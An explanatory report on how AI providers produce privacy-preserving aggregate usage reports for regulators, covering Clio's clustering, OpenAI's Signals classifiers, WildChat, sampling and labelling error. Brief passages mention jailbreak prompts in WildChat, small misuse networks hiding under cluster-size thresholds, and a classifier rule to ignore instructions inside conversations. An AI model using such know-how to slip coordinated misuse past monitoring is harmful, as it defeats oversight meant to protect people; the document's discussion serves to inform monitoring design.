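# Privacy-preserving aggregate reports on AI model usage as a way to inform regulators and international bodies

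## What providers record and what an aggregate report tells an outsider

An aggregate usage report gives counts, shares or group descriptions drawn from many conversations with an AI model, and includes no individual conversation. Providers, the companies that run the models and keep records of their use, compile these reports with software that reads the conversations so that employees don't have to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presented Clio, its system for grouping and describing conversations, in December 2024 and renamed it Anthropic Insights in 2026. OpenAI publishes studies and a data series on the use of ChatGPT. Google researchers have designed a system called Urania, which adds a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal. Regulators and international bodies are among the likely readers, because they want to know how people use AI but have no records of that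 use.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments have very little information about how people use AI. Their main tools test a model before its release, and these tests cannot fully predict what happens afterwards. Providers have the missing information, but *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Anthropic's system of the same name, gives four reasons not to share it: users put private and business matters into their chats, reading those chats can distress reviewers, competitors could learn about a provider's customers from the figures, and millions of messages arrive every day.

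Governments mostly learn what companies decide to publish. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched Signals, a quarterly series on ChatGPT addressed partly to policymakers. Its four areas are adoption over time, regional differences, use at work, and use outside work; misuse is not among them. The series shows which age groups send the most messages and how countries rank by messages per head. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic conceded that a handful of companies hold the data on real use, and that the analyses they publish often address the companies' own questions.

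### What a record holds

Providers record a lot about an ordinary consumer chat. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, the prompts and any uploaded files, the IP address, the date and time of each request, the features used, the device, and a rough location. The provider's safety programs add to this record. When they flag a Claude chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Anthropic could therefore still count its flags from five years ago, but in most cases could no longer reread the chats to check whether the flags were right. A chat that a user deletes is normally removed from Anthropic's storage within 30 days.

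Consumer chat is one of several kinds of traffic. Coding agents, programs in which a model writes and runs code over many steps, produce long records of machine activity with few human messages. Enterprise traffic comes from accounts that an employer buys and administers under a contract. In programmatic access, a customer's software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). These categories overlap. For example, a person can run Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from a consumer account, and consumer retention rules then apply to the session.

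API records contain less and are kept for less time. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts, responses and the outputs of its safety classifiers for up to 30 days, and approved customers can have their content left out of these logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a scheme in which automated systems look for misuse across a customer's related requests, but OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. By contrast, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time.

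Some use never reaches the model's developer in a readable form, or at all. Stein and colleagues traced the supply chain. When someone practises French in Duolingo Max, which runs on an OpenAI model, Duolingo holds the learner's usage data. OpenAI also processes the requests, but its customers expect it to keep them confidential. When someone downloads a model and runs it on a private machine, no company has a record to summarise.

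Users also move between these kinds of traffic, which can distort trends measured in only one of them. Anthropic (2026) found in March that coding tasks were moving from its chat product to automated API workflows. A reader with only the chat figures could have concluded that people were using Claude less for programming.

### One misuse case in four kinds of disclosure

"Usage data" and "transparency" can refer to several kinds of document, and no single one serves every purpose. A hypothetical case helps to distinguish them. A chat service handles 100 million conversations in one month. That month, a fraud ring opens 40 accounts on the service and uses them to generate 6,000 letters, each written as a courteous note from a bank asking a customer to confirm a payment. Banks do send such letters, so no single request looks suspicious.

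Tamkin and colleagues described a similar real case, in which a network of automated accounts used Claude to produce search-engine spam. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and only the pattern across accounts revealed the network.

An aggregate usage report for the month might contain the line "drafting business correspondence, 4% of conversations". That 4% would include the ring's letters, but no reader could identify them from the report.

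An incident report describes one harmful event or operation. If the provider caught the ring and wrote it up, the reader would learn the method, the intended victims, the number of accounts and what the provider did about them. This is far more useful for warning banks. But the report exists only because somebody noticed the ring, and it doesn't show how many others went unnoticed.

A count of enforcement actions would include the ring as 40 of, say, 12,000 accounts closed for fraud. The count rises when fraud rises and also when the provider looks harder, and the reader cannot tell the two causes apart. Stein and colleagues saw a worse problem, which is that a provider gains by detecting less if regulators treat a high count as a bad sign.

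Access to raw records would let an investigator read the letters, notice the shared wording and link the accounts through payment details or internet addresses. It would also expose strangers' conversations to the investigator, and it works only while the records are kept. Even complete records do not show what happened outside the conversations, such as whether any bank customer paid.

Anthropic found the spam network with a version of Clio that falls between these types. For safety work, the company turns off the rule that hides small groups, and it lets staff trace results back to accounts. Clio's published output leaves out small groups and can't be traced to accounts, so a regulator should not assume that it contains everything Anthropic's investigators can see.

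### Samples, prevalence and false positives

Prevalence is the true share of conversations or users that have a given property. The ring's letters have a prevalence of 0.006% (6,000 in 100 million). Providers usually analyse only a sample. A random sample of one million conversations would contain about 60 of the letters, and a sample of 10,000 would more likely than not contain none.

Suppose the provider then runs a classifier, a model or program that assigns each conversation to one of a fixed set of categories, here "fraud" and "not fraud". A false positive is a harmless conversation that it flags, and a false negative is a fraudulent one that it misses. Suppose it catches nine letters in ten and wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand. In the sample of a million, it flags 54 of the ring's letters and about 1,000 harmless conversations. When misuse is this rare, an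 uncorrected count mostly measures the classifier's mistakes. If the provider published that count as a share of the sample, the figure for fraud would be about 0.105%, more than seventeen times the truth (assuming the ring is the only fraud there is). If the ring doubled its output the next month, the published figure would rise only to about 0.111%, a change small enough to be chance.

Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers produced both false positives and false negatives. The classifiers flagged people asking for help with their résumés and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics, but often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation of it. The researchers identified these errors by comparing the classifiers' flags with a second AI model's scores of how worrying each conversation was, so the comparison has errors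 too.

A classifier also needs somebody to define the category beforehand. In clustering, an algorithm groups similar conversations and a model labels each group afterwards, so the 60 bank letters might be put together even if nobody had thought to look for them. The provider would still leave the group out of a published report if it had fewer accounts or conversations than the minimum-size threshold.

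### Three ways a summary can breach privacy

Removing names is not enough to make a summary private. The most obvious failure is identification, where a reader can work out whom a line describes. A cluster labelled "resignation letter for the mayor of a small port town" contains no name, but a reader could probably still identify the mayor.

Inference is less obvious. Suppose a table shows that everyone over 65 in one district who asked about medicines asked about dementia drugs. The table singles out nobody, but if a neighbour knows that a certain old man in the district asks the chatbot about his pills, the neighbour can learn something about his health from the table.

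A summary can also expose a small group without establishing anything about a particular member. If a report shows that people in a village ask unusually often about crossing a border illegally, the police can act against the whole village. Tamkin and colleagues counted this as a breach because their definition of private information includes information about a village of 100 people or a business of 15. They acknowledged that a summary could still reveal something sensitive about a larger community without identifying any member.

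This protection can also hide misuse from regulators. A threshold works by counting, and a fraud ring of 40 accounts may be no larger than the village, so a rule strict enough to hide the village will tend to hide the fraud ring too.

### Why public collections of conversations are a poor substitute

Outsiders can study some conversations. The best-known collection is *WildChat*, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built by offering two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users needed no account, but had to agree twice that the researchers could collect and publish what they wrote. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected about a million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses.

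The terms of the offer influenced who accepted it. Zhao and colleagues expected most users to have ties to the IT community, noted that links on Reddit had brought in more users, and suspected that anonymity attracted people with something to hide. Russia accounted for about 16% of the conversations and China for 10%. At least one of two automated tools flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content, but both tools flagged only 3.73%. So the collection contains misuse, including well-known prompts for tricking a model into breaking its rules, but it can't be used to estimate how common such misuse is elsewhere.

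Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, measured how unusual the collection is by setting a later and larger version of it beside 2024 records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They compared the least active users of each service:

| Subject of conversation | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

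Some trends even ran in opposite directions. Over the periods studied, requests for more complex research grew from 12.7% to 19.2% of tasks on Copilot but fell from 22.7% to 11.3% in WildChat. The later WildChat data also contain many identical templates, evidently from software using the free service as if it were an API, so the main analysis excludes everything from September 2024 onwards. Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, because it belongs to a search engine and the study covered only its English-language interface. But WildChat would mislead a government about the typical AI user, because its own typical user is an enthusiast.

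Researchers still use WildChat because they have little else. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (September 2026) relies on the Australian part of the collection and includes a warning that its comparisons between countries are not nationally representative. One advantage of WildChat over any provider's report is that its text is public, so a sceptic can repeat the analysis. Hicke and Tomlinson, working at Microsoft, released their code and their labels for WildChat but could not release the Copilot conversations.

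### The parts of a reporting channel

A reporting channel is a regular arrangement for a provider to send defined information to a defined recipient outside the company. Its usefulness depends on who asks the question, who computes the answer, who receives it, and who can check it.

For Signals, OpenAI chooses the questions, computes the answers and publishes them in tables that anyone can download. It releases no message text, so nobody outside the company can recompute the tables from the source. In a 2026 pilot by Anthropic, three outside research groups designed their own studies and analysed the aggregate results, but Anthropic still collected the data and computed those results itself, using Clio. A regulator would need a recurring arrangement rather than a pilot.

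Publishing an aggregate report lets anyone criticise the figures, but details of misuse can help attackers, and a breakdown by industry can help competitors. Reporting confidentially to a government avoids both problems, but Stein and colleagues warned that full confidentiality in other industries has allowed conflicts between commercial interests and public safety to develop unseen.

They also compared voluntary reporting with reporting required by law. Voluntary arrangements are less burdensome and easier to change, but they depend on goodwill, and the companies that report the most may not be typical. A law can compel companies to answer, but officials need to know enough to request the right information. In the invented fraud case, a regulator with this power could ask how many groups of accounts share a payment card and send nearly identical prompts. The provider would still do the counting,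 and the regulator would need a way to check the count.

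## Grouping conversations to find uses nobody asked about

Anthropic built Clio for cases where nobody yet knows what to ask. A regulator who asks how many groups of accounts share a payment card, by contrast, already suspects fraud. In Clio, a language model describes each conversation in a sample, an algorithm groups similar descriptions, and a second model names the groups.

Clio's research configuration, which is separate from the version for safety investigations, gives Anthropic employees no access to raw conversations, according to the company's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* The published technical details date from 2024, but Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) indicates that the prompts have stayed substantially the same.

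### One conversation from start to finish

Suppose Marta Oliveira, who owns a bakery in Braga, pastes a letter from her landlord into Claude and asks in Portuguese for a polite reply refusing a 12% rent increase. She then asks for a firmer draft. In her third message, she says her husband has lost his job and asks how to tell the children.

Clio starts with a random sample. Some studies sample conversations directly, so Marta's is as likely to be picked as any other. Others sample Claude's individual replies and keep the conversation around each one, so her conversation, which has three replies, is about three times as likely to appear as one with a single reply. An analyst studying only one subject can add a screener, a yes-or-no question that a model answers about each conversation to decide whether to keep it. Tamkin and colleagues used one to pick out conversations about American politics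 before the 2024 election.

The next step is facet extraction. A facet is usually a question that a model answers about every conversation in the sample. The standard one is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" In 2024 a small, cheap model, Claude 3 Haiku, answered it in at most two sentences of English. For Marta the answer might be that the user wants "to draft a firm but polite letter to a landlord refusing a rent increase on business premises". The answer leaves out Marta's name and Braga because the prompt includes an instruction to omit names, places and all other proper nouns. This instruction is the first of Clio's four privacy layers. Her husband and children are also missing, because the facet covers only the overall request and they were a side issue. Other facets record that the conversation was in Portuguese and that it had three turns, which are counted without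 a model.

Clio then turns the summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. The embedding model gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings, so their points are close together in a space with 768 dimensions. "Contest higher rent for a shop" would be close to Marta's summary, although the two share few words. Clio embeds only the summary, so anything the summary left out doesn't affect the grouping.

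The k-means algorithm divides the points into k clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the total of ‖x − μⱼ‖² over all points, where x is a point and μⱼ is the centre of its cluster. Every point ends up in a cluster, even if it fits none of them well. Someone also has to choose k. Tamkin and colleagues used larger values for larger samples, but kept the values secret because an attacker could use them to work out how much coordinated activity could go on without forming its own cluster. They also described the types of conversation as a continuum, so the borders between clusters are partly arbitrary.

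Suppose Marta's summary is grouped with 140 others about letters to landlords. Clio now applies the second privacy layer, the minimum-size threshold, and her cluster is large enough to pass.

A stronger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024) then reads 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it. It writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that should fit the first set and exclude the second. The cluster contains 141 summaries, so the model has about a one-in-three chance of reading Marta's. The third privacy layer is an instruction to keep private information out of the description. The name might be "Draft letters to landlords about rent and lease terms". For the fourth layer, an auditing model rates how closely each name and description could identify someone, and Clio removes the clusters that fail, such as one named after a bakery in Braga.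 *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes a later attack of the same name on these layers.

A large sample yields thousands of clusters, too many to read through, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds their names and descriptions and groups the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, since the full list may not fit into a model's input. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to a parent category, and renames each parent to fit the clusters assigned to it. The number of categories shrinks by about the same factor at each level, so a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 categories at the top has about 100 categories in the middle. Marta's cluster might fall under "Write formal letters about housing and property" and then under "Draft and edit professional correspondence".

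Analysts see the result as a tree and as a map, on which similar clusters lie close together. They can colour the map by another facet, for example to see which clusters have the most Portuguese. Marta's conversation adds one to the totals for its cluster and the two categories above it, and one each to the cluster's counts of Portuguese and three-turn conversations. A researcher studying how families talk about unemployment would not find her.

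### What a run costs, and what the first large one found

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. Of that, $45.00 pays for the small model to read and summarise the conversations, $3.75 for naming the clusters, and six cents for building the hierarchy. The estimate assumes one summary per conversation and an average length of 1,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Asking more questions or analysing longer material would raise the cost. At the same prices, summarising a coding session of 100,000 tokens would cost more than fifty times as much as summarising the average chat. Even so, cost is unlikely to stop a large provider from producing such a report.

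The first large published run covered one million conversations from Claude.ai's free and Pro plans between 17 and 24 October 2024. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, with over 10% of conversations. Education made up more than 7%, and business strategy and operations nearly 6%. A regulator could have guessed most of this, but the smaller clusters were harder to predict. Tamkin and colleagues listed examples such as dream interpretation, disaster preparedness, crossword hints and counting the letter r in "strawberry". In a separate sample of about 2.3 million conversations, those in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to concern care for the elderly.

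These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The Decoder reported that in later Anthropic data, personal use of Claude.ai had risen from 35% to 42% of conversations, while coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%. Anthropic (2026) described a newer system that samples conversations every day instead of occasionally, so it can show daily and hourly patterns.

### What the 2024 tests established

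Nobody knows the true mix of subjects in real traffic, so Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on conversations they generated themselves. They listed 20 broad subjects, such as financial planning. Claude split these into narrower topics, wrote opening messages in varying lengths, tones and languages, and continued each conversation as if with a real user. This produced 19,476 transcripts in 15 languages.

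Clio summarised and clustered the transcripts without knowing the 20 subjects. In the last step it received the list and placed each cluster under the subject that fitted best. It reconstructed the original categories with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. Accuracy varied little by language, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. It fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 transcripts about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, which would interest a safety regulator most. The researchers attributed the drop partly to overlapping subjects and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the test transcripts worse.

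Staff also checked 200 real conversations against their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations with several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. In a separate check of clusters, about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there.

The synthetic test is good evidence that the steps work together. An error in a summary could have put a conversation in the wrong cluster and then the wrong category, and checking each step alone might have missed that. Judging by the results, Clio is also unlikely to fail badly in any of the 15 languages, at least on ordinary subjects.

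The test on synthetic conversations is weaker evidence about real traffic. Each synthetic conversation started from one assigned topic, but Anthropic estimated that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations in May 2026 covered several, and Clio puts each of those into a single cluster. Claude also wrote and summarised the synthetic transcripts, and its own tidy prose may well be easier for it to classify than a person's slang, sarcasm or half-explained problem.

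The 94% measures only how well Clio files conversations under known headings, because Clio received the 20 subjects before the final sorting. Only an informal comparison tested its ability to invent headings. Most of the invented categories were sensible, but a significant share of the questions about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". The test also doesn't show whether Clio can find a use that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, because the average subject had almost a thousand transcripts.

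In 2026, Anthropic also warned against citing the published accuracy figures, which came from facets about the topic of a conversation, for facets that judge Claude's behaviour or a user's emotions. The 2024 researchers did check one kind of judgement, a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning a conversation was. The model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the order. But a rank correlation compares only the order, so it could be just as high if the model rated almost everything too severely.

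### How the wording of a facet changes the answer

In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that Clio is sensitive to the wording of its questions, and that a poorly worded question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them. Other research suggests the effect can be large. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three models label the same texts under different instructions. Rephrasing a definition without changing its rule changed between 1.4% and 22.2% of the labels, depending on the model and the concept. Substituting a competing definition that scholars also use, such as one that excludes labour strikes from "protest", changed between 2.9% and 61.0%.

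The kind of rewording matters too. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), replacing words with synonyms changed the result by about 3 percentage points, but versions with rearranged clauses differed from other versions by 8 to 28 points. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) concludes that researchers should treat a prompt as a measuring instrument and calibrate it before use. None of these experiments used Clio, so their percentages don't apply to it, but a Clio facet is the same sort of instruction to the same sort of model.

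If a facet is worded to require a judgement about every conversation, Claude will supply one even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. Anthropic gives the example of a facet about the user's attitude to running. Claude might classify a user who asks for book recommendations as someone who dislikes running, on the grounds that readers prefer sitting down. The same kind of error can produce alarming statistics when the facet is about harm.

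Descriptions can also make conversations sound worse than they are, and Anthropic warned that a cluster's name may sound more severe than the typical conversation in it. The prompts for naming categories include the line "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred", because Anthropic wanted real harms to show up. Claude also tends to name a problem, however small, when asked to describe a conversation. It can then label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", or a correct answer given without hedging "overconfidence".

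With public data, an analyst who doubted a cluster could read a sample of its conversations. Clio's research configuration prevents this to protect users, which also makes mistakes harder to detect. Anthropic's own teams compensate by revising their questions many times over several weeks. Outside researchers in the company's 2026 pilot tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the text, but some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results of one facet because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted them.

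### Repairing a badly worded facet

Suppose a safety agency wants to know what harm people do with a chatbot, and proposes the facet "What harm could the user's request cause to other people?" It seems reasonable, but it presupposes a harm in every conversation. A better version has two parts. The screener asks, "Does the user ask for help to deceive, threaten or injure someone? Answer yes only if the user's messages contain evidence of this." Only for a yes does the model go on to answer, "What does the user want to do, and to whom?" Four invented conversations show the difference:

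| Conversation | Original facet | Repaired facet |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's letter to her landlord | Puts financial pressure on a property owner | No |
| Essay on the French Revolution | Helps a student to cheat | No |
| Recipe for walnut cake | Exposes guests to an allergen | No |
| Email posing as a bank to obtain passwords | Helps to steal from bank customers | Yes: trick customers into revealing passwords |

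Clustering the original answers would give four groups of harms and no group of harmless conversations. A reader of the published table would conclude that every use of the chatbot endangers somebody.

The repaired version still lets through false positives, which can outnumber the real cases, as they did with the bank letters. If 50 of 10,000 conversations contain such a request, and the screener catches 45 of them but wrongly passes 1% of the rest, about 145 get through, of which about 100 are false positives. That is still far fewer than 10,000, and the follow-up answers reveal some of the errors, because a cluster about villains in detective novels is easy to recognise as fiction.

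Anthropic recommends either this kind of filtering or an explicit "nothing notable" answer, but the explicit answer can create the opposite error. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added the option "Unknown" to true-or-false logic problems. Three models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. When the researchers removed the option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had avoided, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The extra option made little difference on multiple-choice questions from other tests. The answer format doesn't explain this difference, because the models avoided the true-or-false problems about as often when the researchers relabelled the answers A, B and C. For a facet about harm, a "nothing notable" answer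 could turn an overcount into an undercount, and the only way to find out is to test the question on conversations whose answers are known.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a Clio facet to study friction, meaning anything that slows a user's progress. The researchers first screened each conversation for friction, and 49.7% passed. Without this screener, the model would have had to invent a difficulty for the other half. The open question that followed also allowed the answer "No friction detected", but the researchers had fixed the opening words of the reply as "The friction occurs when", so the screener probably did most of the filtering.

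Shao and colleagues had first tested each draft facet on ten WildChat conversations. The model agreed with the human labels only 56% of the time, and they revised the wording until agreement reached 100%. But with only ten conversations, a facet that mislabels one in five would still get all ten right about one time in nine, even if nobody had tuned it to those ten.

### Discovery and measurement

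With a facet that names only deception, threats and injury, however, the agency will miss any kind of harm that nobody thought of. An open facet, such as the user's overall request, can still reveal one, so the agency has reason to keep both facets.

The open facet, however, is a poor basis for counting. Small differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one subject across several clusters. Letters like Marta's might form one cluster in a first run and two in the next, "dispute rent increases" and "negotiate commercial leases", although nobody's behaviour has changed. Anthropic cautioned that two runs on the same data will produce different clusterings, and that differences in cluster size may reflect randomness in the model's output. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to publish alone, so a published cluster may combine separate activities.

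A regulator who compared cluster sizes from one quarter to the next could therefore mistake a change in how conversations were grouped for a change in how people use the model. The absence of a cluster in Clio's results also does not prove that a behaviour did not occur. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with classifiers that have fixed categories, and using open clusters to show what each category contains. If a run turned up an unexpected cluster of people asking a chatbot to interpret their medical scans, for example, the regulator could define that use and ask the provider to count it the same way every quarter.

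## Counting messages in fixed categories

OpenAI has counted ChatGPT messages in fixed categories since 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to read each message in a large sample and choose labels from lists written beforehand. Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI, and the company later turned their method into the Signals series.

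### How a message gets its label

Suppose Marta, the baker from Braga, had written to ChatGPT instead of Claude, and the sample included one of her messages. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, an internal tool built on a language model first removes personal details from the text, and the system separates the text from her account. The classifier then receives the message with up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, each cut to at most 5,000 characters. It needs this context because a message such as "make it firmer" is unclear on its own.

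Each classification has its own prompt, and OpenAI has published the wording. One prompt has the model judge whether a message is likely to be part of someone's job. Another is for labeling messages as asking (for information or advice), doing (having the model produce something) or expressing (neither). A third has 24 topics to choose from, such as translation or cooking, and the fourth has 332 work activities from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The original study also had a fifth classifier, for interaction quality. Some prompts include a direction to ignore instructions in the conversation, because the model might otherwise respond to "translate this into French" with a translation instead of a label.

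If the sample included Marta's first message, about the landlord's letter, the labels would probably be work, doing and a kind of writing. Her third message, about telling the children that their father had lost his job, would probably be labeled non-work, asking and "relationships and personal reflection". Clio's summary left that message out. OpenAI's method can count it, but the labels don't show that it involves unemployment, and the researchers can't read the message to find out more.

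The researchers also studied how use varied with people's jobs, using a data clean room, a closed computing environment in which analysts can run calculations on combined records without seeing any one person's records. They published no figures from it for groups of fewer than 100 users, according to the privacy section of *How People Use ChatGPT*. Work use was more common among educated people in highly paid professions.

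### The main shares

OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations. *What ChatGPT Users Want* specifies 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025. All the messages came from adults on consumer plans.

Practical guidance accounted for 28.3% of messages, writing for 28.1% and seeking information for 21.3%. Asking made up 49%, doing 40% and expressing 11%. Non-work messages grew from 53% of the total in mid-2024 to about 73% a year later.

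The share of work messages fell by almost half even though their number more than tripled, because non-work messages grew about eightfold over the same year. A regulator who saw only the shares might have concluded that people were using ChatGPT less for work.

### How often people agree with the labels

Since nobody on the project read the users' messages, the researchers tested their classifiers on WildChat conversations, which human labellers could read. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical review of the study, objected that the test used only 149 conversations and that the human labellers often disagreed with one another.

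The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, or a relative of it for more than two labellers:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of items on which the labellers agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human labellers reached a moderate 0.46 on the topic of a conversation but only 0.13 on the quality of the interaction. Agreement on quality is so low that there is hardly a correct label for the classifier to predict, and a published trend in quality would mean little.

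Hicke and Tomlinson had the same difficulty when they judged whether a chatbot had completed the user's request. They agreed on 62% of conversations but would have agreed on about 49% by chance, so their kappa was only 0.25. They concluded that their classifier was mostly detecting whether a task was concrete enough to be completed at all.

People find it easier to agree on whether a conversation is about work. A later study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), used a classifier to sort conversations into work, coursework and personal use. The classifier matched a human's labels 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82, on about 50 conversations per country.

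The same study's classifier was less accurate for "expressing". It found 78% of the conversations that the human labeller had put in this category, but only 35% of its "expressing" labels were right, so it counted 2.2 times as many such conversations as the human did (78 divided by 35). The researchers therefore treated their share for expressing as an upper bound. If OpenAI's classifier overcounted by the same factor, the 11% in OpenAI's study would be closer to 5%. The two studies had different users, so this correction may not apply, but the share for a category of that size could easily be wrong by half.

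Labellers can also disagree because a conversation is unclear. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), two people and a model labelled the same conversations. Agreement among all three was 0.605, while the model's agreement with the human consensus was 0.743. The researchers took this as a sign that some conversations are ambiguous and that the model was not making systematic errors.

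Other researchers now rely on OpenAI's test. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* reused categories and prompts from earlier work on ChatGPT and did no manual check of its own because that work had already validated them. Its data came from WildChat, as did the test conversations, but Signals applies the same classifications to ChatGPT traffic, where error rates may differ because the users are different.

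### From one study to a quarterly series

The first version of Signals, in February 2026, covered 100,000 messages a month from July 2024 to December 2025. GPT-5 mini labelled them using the prompts from the 2025 study. OpenAI grouped the 24 topics into seven categories: practical guidance, seeking information, writing, technical help, multimedia, self-expression and "other/unknown". It published 16 tables, including topics by age group and the work activities of American users. OpenAI adds random noise to the shares to protect privacy.

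Version 3.0 followed on 26 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), this version's data run to September 2026 and cover only plans that individuals manage themselves, while a separate series covers organisations.

In August, OpenAI published its first country-by-country figures on what people use ChatGPT for. *From asking to doing* (2026) put multimedia, which includes making and analysing images, at 7.8% of messages worldwide in the second quarter and above 10% in Brazil and Colombia. Multimedia was the fastest-growing use, and OpenAI linked the growth to an image generator released in April. People were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from users aged 35 and over rose by more than ten percentage points in a year.

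The main advantage of fixed categories is that they make it easier to track change over time, as the multimedia figures show. Image creation had its own label from the start, so analysts could follow its growth month by month. That would have been difficult with Clio's shifting clusters.

Figures that use the same labels may still not be comparable if the messages were sampled differently. The 2025 study sampled conversations and then picked one message from each, while Signals samples messages directly. Suppose 90 people each ask one factual question, and 10 people each send 40 messages in a role-playing game. Role-play would have a 10% share under the study's method but 82% under the Signals method, because it accounts for 400 of the 490 messages. Real traffic is less extreme, but OpenAI acknowledged that the change had altered some of the reported shares. Anyone who joins the study's figures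 to those from Signals may therefore mistake a change in method for a change in use.

Categories can also change between publications. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried within six months of signing up. It used a classifier with 53 task categories instead of 24, so that result can't be compared with the main topic tables.

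Every table in the first version of Signals gives a share or a rank rather than the number of messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) shows Japan rising from 43rd to 35th place in messages per person, and notes that such changes reflect relative movement. A country could fall in the ranking while its use grew quickly. Likewise, if OpenAI added a category for some kind of misuse, that category's share could fall in a year when the number of cases doubled.

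### Matching conversations to jobs

The Anthropic Economic Index also uses O*NET, but it matches conversations with Claude to individual job tasks, which are much more specific than OpenAI's 332 activities. Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (March 2026) found 3,258 distinct tasks in a sample of a million Claude.ai conversations from February. The 100 most common tasks made up 52.3% of classified use worldwide and 47.3% in Australia. Of the Australian conversations, 46% were for work, 7% for coursework and 47% for personal use.

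Anthropic reports clusters of requests alongside these fixed tasks. The general coding assistance cluster made up 16.8% of conversations worldwide and 13.5% in Australia, while health and well-being support was 1.8 percentage points more common in Australia than elsewhere. The clusters cover requests that have no obvious place in the list of job tasks, such as a person asking about their own health.

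Detailed categories need large samples. Australia accounted for 1.6% of the conversations, or about 16,000, and the Northern Territory accounted for 0.1% of those, or about 16. Anthropic used those few conversations to calculate the territory's usage index, which compares a place's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. The index was 0.12 for the territory and 1.20 for New South Wales. That gap is too wide to be chance, but a rise from 0.12 to 0.15 could come from four more conversations.

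A task label also reveals little about who did the task. A teacher who asks Claude to debug a spreadsheet macro adds to the count of computing tasks, although no programmer was involved. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* used the job roles that people give when they sign up for ChatGPT Business. It sorted their messages into generic tasks, tasks within the user's own occupation and tasks that historically belong to another occupation. A labour ministry would learn more from this than from task counts alone, but the method works only for accounts with a stated role.

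Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic can't be combined to describe the whole market. OpenAI's study classed about 30% of ChatGPT use as work, while Anthropic classed 46% of Australian Claude use that way. The first figure is a share of messages from 2024 and 2025, and the second is a share of conversations from 2026. OpenAI's classifier has only two categories, work and non-work, so schoolwork normally counts as non-work, while Anthropic gives schoolwork a separate category. Some of the difference is probably real, but nobody can say how much until both companies use the same measure.

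### Uses without a category

Clio can form a new cluster when a new use appears, but a fixed list has only a leftover category for it. In its topic prompt, OpenAI describes the leftover label, "other", as one that "should be pretty rare", which probably pushes the classifier to fit unfamiliar requests into familiar topics. The published tables combine "other" in one row with unclear messages and questions about the model itself. A new use could therefore spread widely before anyone noticed it in that row.

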